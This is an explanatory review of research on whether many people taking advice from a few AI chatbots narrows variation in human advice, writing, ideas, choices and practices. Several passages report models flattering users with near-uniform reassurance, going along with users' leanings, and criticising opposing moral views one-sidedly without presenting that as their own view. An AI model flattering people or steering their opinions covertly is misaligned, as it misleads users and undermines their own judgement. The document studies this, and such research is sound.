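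Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that more people may already use AI for financial guidance than consult a human financial adviser. Most people never had such an adviser, so a chatbot often replaces a relative's opinion, a guess or no decision at all. Whether variation falls depends on which of these it replaces. Relatives' opinions differ from family to family, so replacing them reduces variation. There is less variation to lose among people who put off saving altogether, because they were already alike in that respect.

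### How far do people follow the advice?

Psychologists measure reliance on advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance that they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a mother thinks bedtime should be 8:00, reads that it should be 7:00 and settles on 7:30, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had about 200 people guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. In another experiment, national security professionals discounted the algorithm's advice more than ordinary participants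 did, and were less accurate as a result.

Even partial reliance of this kind can remove much of the variation in a population. If everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the same advice, the differences between people shrink to (1 − *w*) of their former size, and the variance to (1 − *w*)². When *w* is 0.45, about 30% of the variance is left. If half the population never asks, and the advice matches the average practice, about 65% is left. Selection slows in proportion to the lost variance, as long as people still copy better practices just as readily.

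The weight used in that calculation comes from a guessing game that predates today's chatbots and had no lasting consequences. A parent can't move halfway towards a recommendation to let a baby sleep alone, and may have strong feelings about it. The closest evidence on personal matters is still the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

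Some people also make little use of a chatbot even when they are given one. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 55 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness and could use a chatbot however they liked. Of these, 28 used it only lightly, including 12 who refused to have it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily, so an average would describe neither group well. People may be more willing to take a chatbot's advice on, say, a savings account than to let it write for them.

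Evidence on real decisions is mostly about whether people encountered AI answers, not whether they followed them. Comscore found that about 25% of Americans applying for a credit card had come across AI Overviews, and that roughly 5% applied directly from a page where one appeared. Some of these applicants may have chosen a card before they searched, and others may have scrolled past the overview.

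### The missing figure

The worry's first premise is that many people take advice from few models. There is strong evidence, at least in the United States, that many people consult few models, although the number of companies with a substantial share is rising. The evidence that people follow the advice is much weaker, and none of the figures above gives the share of real decisions that AI advice changed.

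The share of decisions that AI changes is the product of four quantities: the share of people who ask a chatbot, the share of their decisions they ask about, how often they follow the answer, and how often they would otherwise have done something else. Surveys suggest that about half of people ask a chatbot about money, but the other three quantities are guesses. If those people asked about a quarter of their financial decisions, followed the advice three times in four, and would have acted differently in a third of those cases, AI would have changed about 3% of all financial decisions. If they asked about three quarters of their decisions, still followed the advice three times in four, and would have acted differently in three quarters of those cases, the share would be about 21%.

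Choukhmane and colleagues distinguish what models recommend from how people change their behaviour in response, and study only the recommendations. A bank could study the behaviour by offering a financial chatbot to a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups' savings a few years later. But many customers in the other half would now be asking ChatGPT for advice, which would weaken the comparison.

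## Do AI models give everyone the same advice?

The popularity of a few chatbots would do little to reduce variation if they gave different people different advice. Their advice can be uniform in two ways. One model may give all its users the same answer, so that the mother in Hanoi and the father in Auckland both get a seven o'clock bedtime from ChatGPT. Different models may also give the same answer, so that the father gets the same bedtime after switching to Gemini.

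Researchers measure sameness within a model by sending it one question many times, or by describing one problem in the words of many different users. They measure sameness between models by sending one question to several of them. They then choose whether to compare the answers by wording, facts, tone or recommended action. The recommended action matters most for people's practices, but researchers have measured it least often.

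### How similar are the texts?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had typed into a chatbot and sent each one 50 times to each of 25 models. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Within a single model, the average score was above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, an American and a Chinese model both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

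These scores look high partly because Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and will score much higher than that. They looked instead at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models were repetitive, but less so than the first comparison suggested.

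Nobody knows how people would have scored. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of metaphors for time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers gave up collecting human answers online because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Another approach is to count different claims. Researchers can't simply list them, because a claim that appears once in a million answers adds little variety. They use an effective number:

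effective number = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in category *i*. If five categories are equally common, the effective number is 5. If one category makes up 96% of answers and the other four make up 1% each, it is about 1.25.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied this measure to 27 models. They asked about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, and worded each request in 200 ways, as different users might. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. GPT-5 gave the most varied answers, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. The first 40 pages of a Google search had 3,110, or 18.7% more. (The university's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than search, but the correct figure is about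 16%.) The true gap is probably wider, because the web pages covered less of what a search could turn up.

Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, and models given web pages to draw on made more varied claims than those relying on training alone. Larger models, however, made less varied claims than smaller ones. On topics tied to a particular country, answers matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one in five of eight countries. These findings concern facts about the world, and a model that gives varied facts about infant sleep could still recommend the same bedtime to everyone.

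### Reassurance for almost everyone

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) examined advice on 1,280 personal situations that people had posted on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on comments. The situations covered 14 contexts, including debt, depression and infidelity. For each situation, the researchers compared the top-rated human comment with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

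Another AI model scored every reply on how comforting or challenging it was, and on how far it supported a realistic view and the person's own judgement. These two scores were used to sort the replies into five types: constructive support, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, empty comfort, and harshness that suggested no way forward.

Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies used a supportive, reassuring manner, compared with 46.2% of human replies. The effective number of manners was 1.01 to 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people. Human commenters also adapted more to the situation. They used a manner other than the supportive one in 26% of replies about domestic violence, but in 93% of replies to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a quarrel.

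The size of the gap depends on which model does the scoring. The first scorer, GPT-5.4-nano, exactly matched one of the researchers on 73% of the comfort scores but only 47% of the other scores, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more models.

| Source of the replies | Scored by GPT-5.4-nano | Scored by Gemma 4 | Scored by Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 46.2% (3.87) | 13.8% (4.65) | 14.5% (4.37) |
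| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% (1.01) | 78.8% (2.10) | 92.0% (1.42) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% (1.24) | 63.4% (2.82) | 75.3% (2.34) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% (1.45) | 55.4% (3.10) | 65.4% (2.78) |

*Share of replies in the reassuring manner, with the effective number of manners in brackets.*

All three scorers found the models more reassuring and less varied than people, but only the first found almost no variety at all.

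Much of the variety in the human replies was also of little use. By the first scorer's count, 20.2% of human replies gave empty comfort and 20.9% were harsh without being constructive. Together these made up about three quarters of the replies outside the reassuring manner. Few people would miss such replies if a model never wrote them. The more serious loss is constructive challenge, which made up 7.6% of human replies and at most 4.1% of any model's.

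Training models to restore the human mix made their advice worse. Kumar and colleagues trained three versions of a small open model, Olmo 3, to imitate human replies. The effective number of manners rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the human level. But where a person had challenged the poster constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitating models' replies were merely harsh. The researchers then asked 178 Americans with experience of giving advice to rank the replies without knowing their source. They ranked each imitating model's replies above the standard model's only about a quarter of the time, both for what the poster would want to hear and for what would help in the longer term.

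A more careful method worked better. Researchers first trained the model on replies it had written whose approach matched a human's, then trained it further using quality scores. In a second test with 159 raters, they expected this version's advice to help more in the longer term than the standard model's in 56.3% of comparisons, and found the two about equally appealing at first. They also thought the new version's advice was slightly more likely to do harm. Neither test followed people who took the advice.

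All these experiments measure how advice is given. Two equally warm replies can recommend opposite actions, one telling a woman to leave her husband and the other to give him another chance.

### Do models recommend the same actions?

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, came closer to measuring actions. He gave 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum to four inexpensive models and compared their replies with the top-voted comments. One measure was how far the wording leaned towards leaving a partner instead of staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comments averaged 0.58, and the models ranged from 0.20 to 0.40.

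Even on the 891 posts that all four models classified as involving some kind of harm, their replies averaged 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the comments. The gap was widest on 153 posts where at least 70% of commenters favoured leaving. In one case, a woman's husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter told her to "start making an exit plan", while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation and couples counselling.

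Commenters are not necessarily right, since blunt comments get more votes on the forum and leaving can be dangerous or unaffordable. Their advice is also fairly uniform, so someone who turned from Reddit to a chatbot might be exchanging one standard answer for another. The models also differed from each other. DeepSeek's model scored 0.40 and GPT-4.1-nano 0.22, so the choice of chatbot made some difference to the advice. When van Nuenen had the models sort the posts into 70 types of problem, all four chose the same type for only 17.8% of posts. The study counted words and phrases, which only roughly indicate what a reply recommends, and larger models might behave differently.

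The clearest evidence on actions comes from the simulated savers described earlier, because Choukhmane and colleagues converted the advice into amounts of money. About a third of the roughly 1,000 Americans they surveyed owned no shares. If people followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, almost everyone would own some, usually through diversified funds, and shares would make up around 65% of their savings on average. The advice also relied on rules of thumb. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the recommended saving rates, and more than 98% of recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings a year, in line with a rule financial advisers have used since the 1990s.

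Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice, so switching models would have made little difference. But some of the uniformity came from the method. The researchers had a second model convert the written advice into amounts. When they asked for amounts directly, the share of round saving rates fell to 18.7%. They also found fewer round numbers when they replaced people's own short requests with a detailed one written by experts. Users may therefore get more uniform advice when they describe their situation vaguely.

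### Why do the answers converge?

One reason models give similar advice is that different companies build them in much the same way. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to similar designs, the shared task of predicting the next word, and overlapping tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may also use the same sources of text, or train on text written by other models, but the researchers can't check this because companies keep their training data secret. Overlapping text could give models the same factual errors as well as the same tone.

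Another likely cause is training on human preferences. People rate a reply when they read it, before they can know whether the advice works, and they often prefer replies that agree with them. Training on these ratings may therefore produce a model that reassures people.

Olmo 3 allows a partial test, because its developers published a copy from each stage of training. GPT-5.4-nano classified 26.9% of Olmo's replies as reassuring after it had learned to predict text, 70.2% after training on example answers, 78.2% after training on preferences, and 74.0% at the end. Most of the shift therefore came before the preference stage, though preferences may still have had an indirect effect if people or earlier models had shaped the example answers to please readers. Reassurance rose under all three scorers, but the variety of manners fell only under GPT-5.4-nano. It rose slightly under the other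 two, because they classified most of the early model's replies as empty comfort. The first copy also received its questions in a different format, which may explain some of the change.

Models can still answer differently despite both causes. When van Nuenen asked his four models to reply as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%. Kumar and colleagues examined Olmo 3's internal activity before it replied and could identify 75% of the situations that called for constructive challenge, although the model's replies provided it in only 5% of them.

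Models may also agree because the evidence favours one answer. The savers in Choukhmane and colleagues' study got similar advice partly because diversified funds suit most people better than a single company's shares.

### When does the advice depend on the user?

Yousefi and colleagues asked six models how to quit smoking, describing the smoker as one of twelve people, such as a 16-year-old high school student, a 40-year-old lung doctor or a retired postal worker. The advice differed greatly depending on the description. Every model mentioned prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5, for example, mentioned them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds.

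Some of this has a medical reason, since American regulators haven't approved these drugs for adolescents. Five of the six models also gave fewer facts to people who presented themselves as experts than to novices, which is harder to justify. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 out of seven basic facts and gave experts 2.74. The models may treat expertise as a sign that someone already knows the basics, but a doctor who has failed to give up smoking may still want the full list. The experts also had different smoking histories from the novices, so expertise may not fully explain the gap.

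Advice can also depend on what the user already thinks. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 questions without a correct answer to six models. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked for help with the same question, once from a user who leaned towards the model's choice and once from a user who leaned the other way. Two other models scored the replies from +4, for strong support of the model's choice, to −4, for strong support of the alternative. If *a* is the score when the user leans towards the model's choice and *b* the score when the user leans away, then:

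influence of the model's own choice = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2

influence of the user's leaning = (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2

A model that always agrees with the user scores 4 and then −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. A model that always backs its own choice scores 4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

On public policy, the models fell into three groups. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen 3.8 and Ministral followed the user's leaning. Grok 4.6 mostly argued for its own choice. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. All six could argue either side almost equally well when asked, so these differences came from training, not ability. A company could therefore change how much its chatbot agrees with users.

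On moral questions, the models argued harder for their own choices. When a user leaned against a model's choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't present the criticism as its own view. This could make users' opinions more alike without their noticing, at least among people who ask the same model. A chatbot that went along with each user's view would leave existing differences in place.

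### Are these differences useful?

Cultural selection benefits most from variation between people in similar circumstances, because they can learn about a practice by comparing results. Advice tailored to circumstances may be better for each person, but it produces little variation of this kind. If every model recommends one treatment to teenagers and another to adults, all teenagers get the same advice, and anyone comparing them with adults will struggle to separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of age.

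Some of the tailoring resembles stereotyping. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex. Calling the writer a woman lowered the recommended share of diversified stocks by about half a percentage point each time. Differences between the requests women and men wrote lowered the share recommended to women by almost another point. The researchers cite a study of 33 models that found an average gap of 1.8 points between the sexes. Such a bias makes women's savings more alike, even as it makes them differ from men's.

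Other differences come from phrasing and chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same request five times, the recommended share of stocks typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that repeating a request moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, whereas changing the user's answer about willingness to take risks moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. It is reasonable for an adviser to respond to that answer if people give it consistently, but some households in the study had given different answers at different times. For them, swapping one answer for the other moved the recommendation by 24 to 35 points, so the same saver could get very different advice at different times.

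Random differences in advice should be easier to learn from than tailored ones. If chance alone gives two similar savers different advice, any lasting difference in their results is probably due to the advice, as in a randomized medical trial. But the differences are too small and short-lived for anyone to learn from. Suppose one saver puts 60% into stocks and another 67%, and stocks return five percentage points a year more than the alternative. The second saver gains an extra 0.35% of their wealth in a typical year, which ordinary market swings would hide. The next year, the chatbot might give the first saver the higher figure. Chance can also affect how people write without making them more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants' own advice picked up wording from their conversations with a model, but the researchers found no convergence between participants.

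Differences between languages could last longer, because language separates groups of people. Won (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested eight models on 600 questions about personal relationships in 13 languages. The models recommended different actions when they answered in a language than when they answered in English while role-playing a native speaker of that language. In the English role-play, they more often favoured confronting the other person. The language of a conversation can therefore affect a model's advice, but the study didn't test whether that advice matched what people in each country would give one another.

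## Do people who use AI become more alike in what they write, choose and do?

Similar advice reduces variation only if it influences the people who receive it. Researchers have looked for this influence mostly in writing, because texts are easy to collect and a program can compare thousands of them. Fewer studies have examined people's ideas, their choices or what they do at work.

### Wording

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The researchers scored how complex the writing was, calculated how much the scores varied in each month from January 2018, and checked whether the variance changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

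The variance fell in all three sources. It dropped at once among news articles and gradually among Reddit stories. Among abstracts it had already been falling since 2018, but the monthly decline nearly tripled. The amount of AI-written text also predicted later changes in variance among stories and abstracts, but not among news articles. The result for stories is fragile because the test used a 20-month lag, which meant estimating about 40 quantities from about 60 usable months.

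The researchers also ran an experiment in which three models rewrote 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They found statistically significant falls in variance of 21% to 50%. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%, although that rise may have been due to chance.

87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original, so by their measure the content hardly changed. But a text can stay close to the original overall and still reach a different conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues had three newer models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, using a human expert's feedback. The students' own revisions were small and varied in direction, while the models' were larger and all moved the essays in a similar direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A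 model asked only to fix the grammar deleted the "perhaps" and added a condition under which America would be ready.

Sourati and colleagues also trained programs to guess an author's age group from their writing. After AI rewriting, the guesses were little better than chance. The study didn't test human readers, but if they also lose cues to a writer's age or other groups, group boundaries might weaken, because people judge partly from language who belongs to their own group.

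Wording can become more alike both within and between groups. In the 118-person experiment mentioned earlier, AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*). Writing also became more similar within each country, according to Liu Xia (刘霞, 2026) in *AI与人*.

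### Ideas

AI affects ideas most when it supplies them at the start. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one short idea for a story, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

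Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which here meant roughly how publishable a story was, by 9.0%. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost zero for the most creative. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could request one idea and by 0.72 points when they could request five. Unaided stories spanned 8.1 points on this scale, so the increases are about a tenth of that range.

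Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with AI but writers as a whole produce a narrower range of stories. Payoff-biased copying could make the dilemma worse, because people who copy successful writers will also copy their habit of asking an AI for ideas.

Later experiments mostly agree. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of *d* = 0.334, which means the two groups' average similarity scores differed by about a third of a standard deviation, a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick one work made with AI and one made without it, the AI-assisted work would be closer to the others in its group about 59% of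 the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Parents who ask about bedtime also have a defined problem, so the average may understate how much AI narrows practical ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of diversity in real essays and artworks, and signs that some of the similarity persisted when people went on to a new task, though both findings rest on few studies. They told Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that these effects are often subtle in single cases but may matter when so many people use AI.

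The loss of variation isn't inevitable. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received ideas from it, and some thought of their own metaphor and then had AI help explain it. Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic.

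| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI polished the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

*Average similarity of the metaphors. Higher numbers mean less variety.*

Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not detectably when it only polished the explanations. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the polished texts were also more alike than the unaided ones. Polishing therefore made the wording more uniform but left the ideas varied. The same could be true of practices. A mother who asks a chatbot for a bedtime plan may get the same plan as everyone else, but if she only asks it to tidy up her own, she keeps her plan.

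Non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers when they worked alone, but the gap was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. AI may not have removed the gap, because the test of whether it had changed was inconclusive. Non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language produced slightly more varied metaphors than those who used English. The researchers also gave models the backgrounds of the real participants and had them play those people, but even the best model produced only about 75% of the variety of the people who worked without AI.

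However, another 351 people rated metaphors based on AI ideas higher, so most writers had a reason to choose the method that reduced variety, as in the story experiment. Non-native speakers were the exception, because working in their own language improved both their ratings and the variety of the metaphors.

### Choices

People who write a story with an AI still decide what to keep, but they decide much less when an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, picks a film or orders groceries for them. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (2025), Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues tested how such delegation affects people's choices.

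The researchers began with 1,000 American Facebook users and had GPT-4o repeatedly choose between two pages that a user followed. A generic agent was given no information about the user. A personalised agent was given their age and sex, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. Compared with random picks from the same pairs, both agents slightly favoured popular pages (*d* = 0.21 for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one). The personalised agent also narrowed the range of topics within each person's selection (*d* = 0.31). That is a loss for the individual, but it isn't homogenisation, because people with narrow tastes can still differ from one another.

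In a second study, 348 participants made 12,097 choices from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts. The generic agent chose much more popular items than the participants did (*d* = 2.20). This is almost inevitable, because an agent without information about its users cannot tailor its choices to them. The personalised agent, which received a summary of each participant's ChatGPT history, chose less popular items than the participants did (*d* = 0.74). Personalisation may therefore preserve or even exaggerate differences between people.

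In the same study, some participants saw the catalogue in random order, while others saw it sorted by ChatGPT, either with or without information about the participant. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were, although an AI that made the choice for them could change the outcome a great deal. But sorting is a weak form of advice, since participants could still see all 150 items, whereas a chatbot usually names only a few.

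None of the agents' choices took effect. No Facebook user followed a page because GPT-4o had picked it, and nobody had to watch the films the agents chose. The experiments measure how choices would change if people delegated them, not how many people would delegate them.

### Conduct

Scientists' choice of research topics is closer to a practice, because it shapes years of their work and other scientists copy it. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined 41.3 million natural science papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than research that didn't.

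Abdulhai and colleagues cite this research as evidence about language models, but it covers several decades of AI, much of it software for analysing data. The narrowing probably comes more from the availability of data than from shared advice, since AI tools work best on topics with plenty of data. Scientists who take up AI may also differ from those who don't, so the tools may not explain all of their success. The study still shows that a useful method can draw many people to the same topics without anyone recommending those topics.

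Liu describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles, in which authors published more after ChatGPT's release and their articles became more similar in content and style. The study compares articles from before and after the release, so other changes in science could have contributed.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues studied records of real conversations with GPT models and found that the diversity of concepts fell suddenly and stayed lower after some new versions came out. They argue that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from the result. But diversity also rose in some periods, so the decline was not steady. A new version can also attract different users or encourage existing ones to use it for different tasks, and either could change the mix of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs.

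### How can everyone shift without becoming alike?

AI can shift a whole population in one direction without changing the differences between people. Suppose four families put their children to bed at 7:00, 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00, and a chatbot changes their habits in one of two ways.

| Bedtime before | Every family moves 30 minutes earlier | Every family moves halfway to 7:30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 6:30 | 7:15 |
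| 8:00 | 7:30 | 7:45 |
| 9:00 | 8:30 | 8:15 |
| 10:00 | 9:30 | 8:45 |
| **Average: 8:30** | **8:00** | **8:00** |

The average moves by half an hour in both cases. The gaps between families stay the same in the first case and halve in the second. The general rule is:

variance after = variance before + variance of the changes + 2 × cov(starting point, change)

If everyone changes by the same amount, the last two terms are zero and the variance stays the same. It falls only if people who start far from the average move towards it strongly enough to make the covariance negative. A study that reports only a change in the average therefore can't show that people have become more alike.

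*Deflecting the Value Compass* reports an experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. They did this three times and filled in a questionnaire about their values each time. Before writing the second time, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

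After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal goals, especially success and status, relative to concern for others and tradition. Compared with the control group, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). All three chatbots moved them in much the same direction. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants considered without AI. Other effects may last longer. In an experiment Liu describes, a writing assistant with a hidden slant still affected users' opinions weeks later.

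Despite this common shift, the researchers found no sign that participants had come to rank their values more alike. Immediately after the conversations, their rankings differed slightly more than before, relative to the control group, but by the third dilemma there was no detectable difference. Their written advice did not detectably converge either, even though replies from the same chatbot were far more alike than the messages participants wrote to it.

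Variation did shrink in how strongly people put some values above others. By the third dilemma, it had fallen by 39% relative to the control group, partly because the control group's answers became more varied. The researchers take this to mean that participants had become more alike in how strong their priorities were, but not in what those priorities were.

The null result is limited because, with 50 people per chatbot, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about a quarter or more in the overall spread of values. The control group also read AI text, so the comparison would miss any convergence caused by reading alone. Still, the result is direct evidence against the assumption that a common influence must make people alike.

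Cultural selection depends on differences that people can compare. If the chatbot persuades every family to move bedtime by half an hour, their bedtimes still differ, so they can compare earlier ones with later ones and copy what works. But if it also persuades every family to start playing white noise all night, no family is left without it for comparison.

### Do people create new differences?

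People may also react to uniformity by trying to stand out. Liu summarises a *Nature* article of September 2026 in which Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, looks at globalisation over the long term. Acerbi points out that some broad measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, have fallen, but new cultures keep appearing on a smaller scale. According to Liu's summary, this resilience comes from a desire to be distinctive, which grows stronger when people worry that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Some writers already avoid words and sentence patterns that they associate with AI.

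*Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* (Acerbi and De Courson, 2025) presents a related model that suggests another source of resistance. When people influence one another but also have their own preferences, even weak preferences determine where the culture settles. If the same holds for AI's influence, families with different needs might drift back to different bedtimes. But the model supports lasting diversity only where preferences differ. If nearly everyone shared a preference, people would converge with or without AI.

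*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that some uniformity can even help create new ideas. If AI makes knowledge within each field more consistent, people may find it easier to combine knowledge from different fields. The paper adds that this depends on how people use the technology. It also depends on fields remaining different from one another, much as the groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game needed different discoveries to combine.

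The desire to be distinctive probably preserves variety more in some areas than in others. In *Where Consumers Diverge from Others* (2007), Jonah Berger and Chip Heath found that people were more likely to avoid the majority's choice in areas that express identity, such as music and hairstyles, than in practical ones such as dish soap. Few people choose a pension fund to stand out, and few others would know which one they chose. The desire to be distinctive may therefore keep writing and fashion varied while practices that nobody sees converge. How parents handle infant sleep falls in between, because it is private but many parents regard it as part of their family's identity.

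### How far do results on texts apply to practices?

The evidence is strongest for wording, which matters least here. The fall of 21% to 50% is in variance, the quantity that limits selection in the Price equation, but it is variance in sentence complexity, not in what people do. The results on ideas are more relevant, since people have to think of a practice before they can try it. They support the claim that people who get their ideas from AI consider a somewhat narrower range of options.

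Practices could converge less or more than ideas, depending on the practice. Parents will soon abandon a recommended plan if their baby screams all night, and relatives, work and the size of the home also limit what they can do. These constraints should keep such practices more varied than ideas. But some decisions give no such feedback. A saver who accepts a recommended pension fund may not think about it again for decades, and if an AI agent invests the money itself, the saver doesn't even get the chance to choose something else.

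The studies of values and choices give further reason to doubt that using AI automatically makes people more alike. People can shift in the same direction and still differ from one another, and a personalised agent can make their choices more distinctive. The evidence therefore does not show that AI has already made important practices more uniform, though this remains plausible where people adopt AI's suggestions whole and get little feedback.

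Researchers could test this by measuring practices directly, for example by repeating the sleep survey of 17 countries and regions and asking parents whether they use a chatbot for advice. If bedtimes in Vietnam and New Zealand had moved closer together mainly among parents who use one, that would be much better evidence than another comparison of essays. Those parents might also be younger or richer than the rest, though, which could explain the change instead.

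## What do simulations predict when a whole population consults the same AI?

ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody can yet observe its effect on a practice that takes generations to develop. Researchers simulate the process instead. They program a population of imaginary people, score how well each person's practice works, and let them copy one another, experiment or consult an AI over many rounds. The results describe these scores, not texts or real practices, and they follow from the researchers' assumptions. The simulations are most useful for finding out which assumptions must hold for a shared AI to slow improvement.

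### How skills improve or decay

The model that researchers later extended to AI comes from Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. He developed it to explain why Tasmanians had lost useful tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians were making bone tools 18,000 years ago, but these disappeared from the archaeological record more than 3,000 years ago.

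In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. Most fall short, and the typical shortfall is *α* (alpha). But learners misunderstand different details and try different things, so their results vary, and *β* (beta) measures how widely they spread. A few lucky learners outdo the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. Skill therefore changes in each generation by:

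change = −*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577)

Here *N* is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Henrich used for the learners' results. A larger shortfall slows improvement, and a wider spread speeds it up. Having more learners also speeds it up, because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten.

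Suppose *α* is 7 and *β* is 1 for making fishing nets. Skill then rises by 0.49 per generation with 1,000 learners, falls by 0.21 with 500, and stays constant with about 616. A population that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours could therefore lose a skill even though nobody has become less intelligent. Skills that are easy to copy have a smaller *α* and survive in smaller populations, which fits the Tasmanian record, where stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared.

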